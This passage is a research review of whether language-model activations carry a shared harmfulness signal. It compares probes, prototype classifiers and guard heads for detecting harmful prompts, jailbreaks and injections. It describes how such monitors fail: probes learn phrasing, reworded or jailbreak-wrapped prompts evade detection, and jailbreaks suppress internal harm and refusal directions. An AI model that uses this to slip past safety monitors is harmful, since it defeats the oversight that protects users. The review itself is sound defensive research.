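The "after" scores measure performance on data like the training set, so the ranking might change on other datasets. Liao and colleagues tested only the Llama Guard version on outside data, two collections of real companion conversations. Its F1 was 42.0 on one and 59.3 on the other. Those scores are higher than the 27.5 and 30.4 of the original Llama Guard 3 given the same policy, but lower than the roughly 46 and 88 that flagging everything would have scored. The results show which base model works best with this training set, but they don't show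 which transfers best because the two Qwen versions weren't tested on outside data.

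## Probing experiments on a shared harmfulness signal

Language models may represent harmfulness the same way internally, whichever dataset a prompt comes from. If so, a probe trained on a few datasets could detect harm in all the others. Two sets of probing results seem to conflict. In one, probes that score 99% on familiar data catch less than half of the harmful prompts from new sources. In the other, a single direction in activation space usually ranks attacks from an unseen source above harmless prompts.

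### The hypothesis

Let h(x) be a model's activation vector for a prompt x. The hypothesis is that some direction w satisfies

P[w·h(x⁺) > w·h(x⁻)] ≈ 1

for a harmful prompt x⁺ and a harmless prompt x⁻ from any dataset, including datasets that played no part in finding w. Ignoring ties, this probability is the AUC. A stronger version adds a single threshold that separates harmful from harmless prompts everywhere, which a probe can fail to provide even if it ranks prompts well.

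Good transfer alone would not prove the hypothesis, because w could track something that often accompanies harm, such as alarming words or the model being about to refuse. The evidence would be stronger if w still transferred well when the harmless test prompts shared the wording and topics of the harmful ones, and if it outperformed a classifier that used only the text. If a probe flagged harmless text because of its phrasing, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, or at least evidence that the probe had not found the signal.

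### Probes that learned phrasing

The main evidence against a shared harmfulness signal comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last layer's activations at the last token, using support vector machines, which are standard classifiers that fit a boundary between two classes. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval, a prompt set from the BeaverTails project, or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and on HarmBench and AdvBench.

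| Base model | Harmful training set | Correct on familiar data | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
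| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Each unseen dataset contains only one class, so these figures depend on where the threshold falls. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain them fully, though, because Wang and colleagues tested seven models with two training sets each, and in nine of the 14 combinations the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

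The probes had probably learned to tell questions from instructions. The two harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that treated questions as harmful would do well in training but then classify harmful instructions as harmless. Results from the first layer fit this explanation. Probes there scored 94% to 98% on data similar to their training data, even though the last token's activations had had little chance to incorporate information from the rest of the prompt. The last token itself, perhaps a question mark, may have been nearly enough to classify these prompts.

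Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that punctuation alone separates another common pairing, AdvBench and Alpaca, with an AUC above 0.99. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a punctuation mark, normally a full stop, and almost no Alpaca prompt does.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers that only count words and short phrases. These scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. This shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart by wording, but not that the probes rely on the same cues. For a more direct test, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table covers probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset.

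| Base model | Harmful dataset | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

These probes relied on phrasing, and replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network barely reduced the false alarms on the rewrites. The experiment lacks a control that paraphrases the harmful prompts in the same way, so the low figures in the last column could mean that the probes pass anything in the paraphrased style.

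The probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words but are harmless. But nothing in Alpaca would have taught them that a prompt about killing can be harmless. The experiments therefore show what a probe learns from an easy contrast, but not what else the activations contain.

The models themselves could classify prompts much more accurately than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether prompts were safe, it labeled 99.5% of HarmBench prompts unsafe and every Alpaca and Dolly prompt safe. The probes had missed information that the same model could use to answer the question.

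### A common direction across nine sources

David and Fomin provide the main evidence for a shared signal. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts (plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections). In one analysis, they averaged the activations of malicious prompts from all sources but one and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. They then tested whether the resulting direction separated the remaining source's malicious prompts from a shared pool of harmless prompts. The average AUC was 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B.

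On Gemma-4-12B, the AUC was only 0.74. Directions calculated separately for each source had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, so they were close to perpendicular. Adding a short text after the user's message and reading the activations at the end of that text raised the AUC to about 0.93. Any text had roughly this effect, even an unrelated fact about the ocean, so Gemma's improvement seems to come largely from reading the activations at a different position. When the added text was an instruction to classify the message, the average cosine similarity rose to 0.90.

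Some of that agreement may be automatic, because directions that start from the same harmless average will partly align even when the attacks have nothing in common. For example, if the harmless average and two attack averages are all equally far apart, the two directions form a 60° angle, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of 0.90 is well above that, so malicious prompts from different attacks seem to differ from harmless ones in a similar way.

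A direction that detected adversarial style or unusual requests, rather than harmfulness, might also do well, because the harmless prompts come from four collections of ordinary chat and instructions. The analysis also held out the source of the attacks but apparently not the source of the harmless prompts, which makes the test easier than a full leave-one-dataset-out experiment.

For their main results, David and Fomin trained linear probes with each dataset held out in turn, and compared different added texts. One was an instruction to label the input "malicious" or "benign", and another used the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with recall measured at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless pool.

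| Held-out dataset | AUC, no added text | AUC, A/B | AUC, malicious/benign | Recall, no added text | Recall, A/B | Recall, malicious/benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 78% | 37% | 94% |
| HarmBench | 0.809 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 24% | 5% | 45% |
| WildJailbreak | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 18% | 11% | 43% |
| Mosscap | 0.828 | 0.854 | 0.839 | 5% | 26% | 32% |
| *Average of all nine* | 0.898 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 31% | 22% | 51% |

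The meaningless labels raised AUC as much as the meaningful ones, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Asking the model for any classification might make many properties of a prompt easier to detect, or it might lead the model to draw on its safety training. David and Fomin suggest repeating the experiment with an unrelated property, such as the type of task, to tell these explanations apart.

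The results differ for recall at the strict threshold, a 1% false-positive rate. Naming the malicious and benign classes instead of labeling them A and B raised recall by 28 points, with gains on all nine datasets. Gemma gained about seven points and Qwen hardly any. Meaningful labels may therefore help some models with the clearest cases, although recall at this threshold is a noisy measure.

### Why the two sets of results differ

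Part of the conflict comes from comparing accuracy with ranking. On HarmBench, David and Fomin's probe has an AUC of 0.81 with no added text, while Wang and colleagues' probe has an accuracy of 29%. The two results are closer than they first appear, because David and Fomin's probe catches only 24% of HarmBench at a 1% false-positive rate. It is still the better probe, since Wang and colleagues' flagged 14% of the harmless Dolly prompts to reach 29%.

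The training data explain more. The next table compares three probes of the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, none of which were trained on HarmBench. MLPM is the method from *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, and its recall is calculated from its F1 score. The three experiments used slightly different versions of HarmBench.

| Probe | Harmful training data | Harmless training data | HarmBench caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
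|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval | Alpaca | 29% | 14% of Dolly |
| David and Fomin, no added text | Eight sources, mostly jailbreaks and injections | Mostly ordinary chat and instructions | 24% | 1% of a shared pool |
| MLPM | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix, with many alarming but harmless prompts | 99% | 4% of Alpaca |

Llama's activations evidently contain enough information to detect nearly all HarmBench requests with few false alarms, but how well a probe uses that information depends largely on its training examples. Using many sources isn't enough, since David and Fomin's probe had eight but its training data included few plain harmful requests once HarmBench was held out. WildGuardMix contains thousands of such requests, along with harmless prompts that resemble them.

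The harmless examples matter most on XSTest. MLPM's F1 of 97.4 on Llama means it wrongly flagged at most 4% of the safe prompts, compared with at least 40% for Wang and colleagues' probes. HERALD, which Mohammad and Bayazıt trained on the same data, also scored well on XSTest. Because WildGuardMix overlaps with XSTest, these scores are poor evidence of transfer, but they show that the activations can separate innocent from harmful uses of alarming words.

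A probe fitted to very little data can also transfer well if the new prompts have a similar form. Llorente-Saguer removed the prompts' final punctuation and fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts on each of 12 small models. On average, the directions separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.961 and HarmBench from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUC of 0.979. But AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of short instructions, so this transfer is easier than the one from questions to instructions that Wang and colleagues tested.

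The AUC was higher for XSTest's safe prompts than for Alpaca's, although XSTest's contain alarming words and should have been harder to separate from harmful prompts. XSTest's safe prompts are mostly questions, so the probe may still have benefited from a difference in form. Testing it on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which differ from the safe ones by small edits, would have controlled for that difference.

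*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested whether a harmfulness probe transfers between languages and found that the result depended on the harmless test prompts. Transfer was nearly perfect when these were clearly benign, but when they resembled harmful prompts, the same kind of probe lost most of its ability to distinguish the two in languages with little training text. Poor translation did not explain the loss. High AUC against ordinary chat, as in David and Fomin's experiments, is therefore weak evidence of a signal specific to harm.

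### Latent prototypes and ShieldHead

MLPM's prototypes are the average activations of the harmful and harmless training examples, so it needs labels but no retraining of the language model. To measure how far a new prompt is from each prototype, it uses the Mahalanobis distance

d(h, μ) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

where μ is a prototype and Σ measures how activations vary within a class. If features vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation. A difference of 2 counts as 0.5 for a feature with a standard deviation of 4, but as 4 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

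At Llama's last layer, correcting for spread by replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance raised average F1 over the eight benchmarks from 77.2 to 86.3. Using several layers raised it to 88.3. The most useful layers were in the middle of Mistral but near the end of OLMo2, so the best place to look for the signal depends on the model.

Subtracting the two squared distances gives a linear score along Σ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe), the same kind of direction HERALD uses. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that HERALD's directions agree across random splits of one training set, but they did not compare directions from different datasets, which the hypothesis is about.

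Training checkpoints of OLMo2 suggest that much of the usable signal appears during instruction tuning. MLPM's average F1 rose from 54 to 72 early in pretraining, by about six more points over the rest of pretraining, and by about ten more with instruction tuning. Flagging everything would score about 70 on the eight benchmarks, so instruction tuning accounts for a large part of the improvement over that baseline. Across four model families, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks was also smaller for instruction-tuned models than for pretrained ones. Wang and colleagues found no such benefit. Their probes caught 46.7% of AdvBench on pretrained Llama and 41.7% on the instruction-tuned version. Those probes may have learned phrasing, in which case a clearer harm signal might help them little.

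Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, tested whether a chat model's existing activations are as useful as a retrained guard model. ShieldHead is a small neural network attached to the chat model's last layer. It scores every token as the model writes, so it can flag a reply before it is finished. Xuan and colleagues had labels only for whole prompts and responses, so they first gave each token the label of the text it came from. They then adjusted each token's label according to which class prototype its activations most resembled.

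They trained ShieldHead on WildGuard's training data and compared it with a version of WildGuard built on the same base model, Gemma-2-9B.

| Classifier (F1) | XSTest | OpenAI Mod. | ToxicChat | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldHead, existing activations | 95.1 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| WildGuard, retrained model | 93.2 | 72.1 | 65.9 | 82.0 | 83.8 |

ShieldHead transfers about as well as the retrained model while training roughly 1% as many parameters. Its biggest lead is on SafeRLHF, where published scores conflict. XSTest influenced the training data of both classifiers, so it is not a fully unseen benchmark for either. Results on the other three benchmarks are mixed. Even so, much of what lets a guard model transfer seems to be present in the chat model before guard training.

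However, the information may not lie along a single direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-layer head scored about five points higher than a single-layer head on these outside benchmarks. Xuan and colleagues caution that most of the training data is synthetic and that ShieldHead needs testing on more datasets.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model's activations also contain information about whether it is about to refuse. Models refuse many harmful requests, so a probe for harmfulness could score well by predicting refusals. Such a probe would fail on jailbreaks that the model obeys.

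In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) present evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction usually produced refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. They also found that a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

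This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that changing the direction changes what the model does, but the direction may still differ between datasets.

Llorente-Saguer also tested the separation on public versions of models whose refusal direction other people had removed. The harm probe's AUC on these was within 0.003 of its AUC on the ordinary versions. Detection therefore doesn't depend on the model's ability to refuse, at least for plainly worded English requests.

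The same experiments cast doubt on there being a single harmfulness direction. Taking the maximum of each activation feature over the prompt's tokens gave a direction about 73° away from the one found at the last token. Each direction had an AUC above 0.90, even on activations collected the other way. Removing the last-token direction barely affected detection from the maximum values. A model may have one harmfulness signal that appears differently at different token positions, or it may have several signals.

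*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. According to the paper, jailbreaks work by suppressing both directions before the model starts its reply. A probe on either direction would then be least reliable on jailbreak prompts, where a separate check is most needed.

### Probes and classifiers that see only the text

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested these ideas on 15 chat models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Zhao and colleagues had located the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the last formatting token before the reply. Mishra and colleagues read activations at both positions.

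To find out whether a score follows a model's own refusals, Mishra and colleagues took pairs of models, A and B, and the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that model A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one it answered, and π_BA the same for model B. The test statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Π would be 0 if both models gave every prompt the same score, because A refused exactly the prompts that B answered. It would be 1 if each model's score perfectly followed its own refusals. For Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built from class averages, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. Its scores therefore reflect a judgment largely shared between models at the earlier position, and much more of each model's own decision at the later one.

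In Fomin's experiments, reading the activations four tokens later raised recall on HarmBench but lowered it on LLMail. The later activations may have reflected Llama's tendency to refuse plain harmful requests, which would be little help in detecting emails written to hijack an assistant.

The signal at the end of the instruction was not very robust. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 prompts reworded to suggest the wrong label. The harmful ones used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and the harmless ones used alarming words or jailbreak-style wrapping. The training data contained no version of any test prompt, original or reworded. The table gives medians over the 15 models, with each threshold set to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused.

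| Classifier | Input | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.809 | 32% |
| Small neural network | Activations | 0.809 | 36% |
| Weighted word counts | Text | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.794 | 33% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.811 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, no further training | Text | 0.811 | 40% |
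| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32% |

All the classifiers except Llama Guard 3 were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class. Sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning from a separate, much smaller language model, worked about as well as the chat models' activations, so most of what transferred in this test was information already available from the text's meaning. This suggests that probing a large model adds little, though it does not rule out a shared harmfulness signal.

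Every activation probe had an AUC of at least 0.998 on familiar data, so testing only on that data would have hidden these differences. Mishra and colleagues also cite a study by Schwarz in which AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

Detection improved when the model's activations were read just before its reply. At that point, Latent Guard, trained on 100 examples per class, caught 44% of the harmful prompts. But probes built to detect refusal did equally well, and the linear probe got worse when given more examples labelled for harm, which should have helped if it was detecting harmfulness. It beat the model's own refusals by about 8 points with 100 examples per class, but fell about 2 points behind them with 2,000.

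Some of Latent Guard's apparent gain over the refusals also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched replies for stock phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

The activations clearly outperformed the text only on harmful requests presented with a persuasive justification. On these, the linear probe at the end of the instruction had an AUC 0.11 higher than the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and it was ahead on all 15 models. This is the experiment's best sign of a harm signal that goes beyond wording, though the advantage appeared only with 2,000 training examples per class.

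The probe also seemed much less affected by alarming words in harmless prompts. With a threshold set using only those prompts, it caught far more harm than the model's refusals did, while the sentence-embedding network gained only three points. At that threshold, however, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping, while the model refused 4%.
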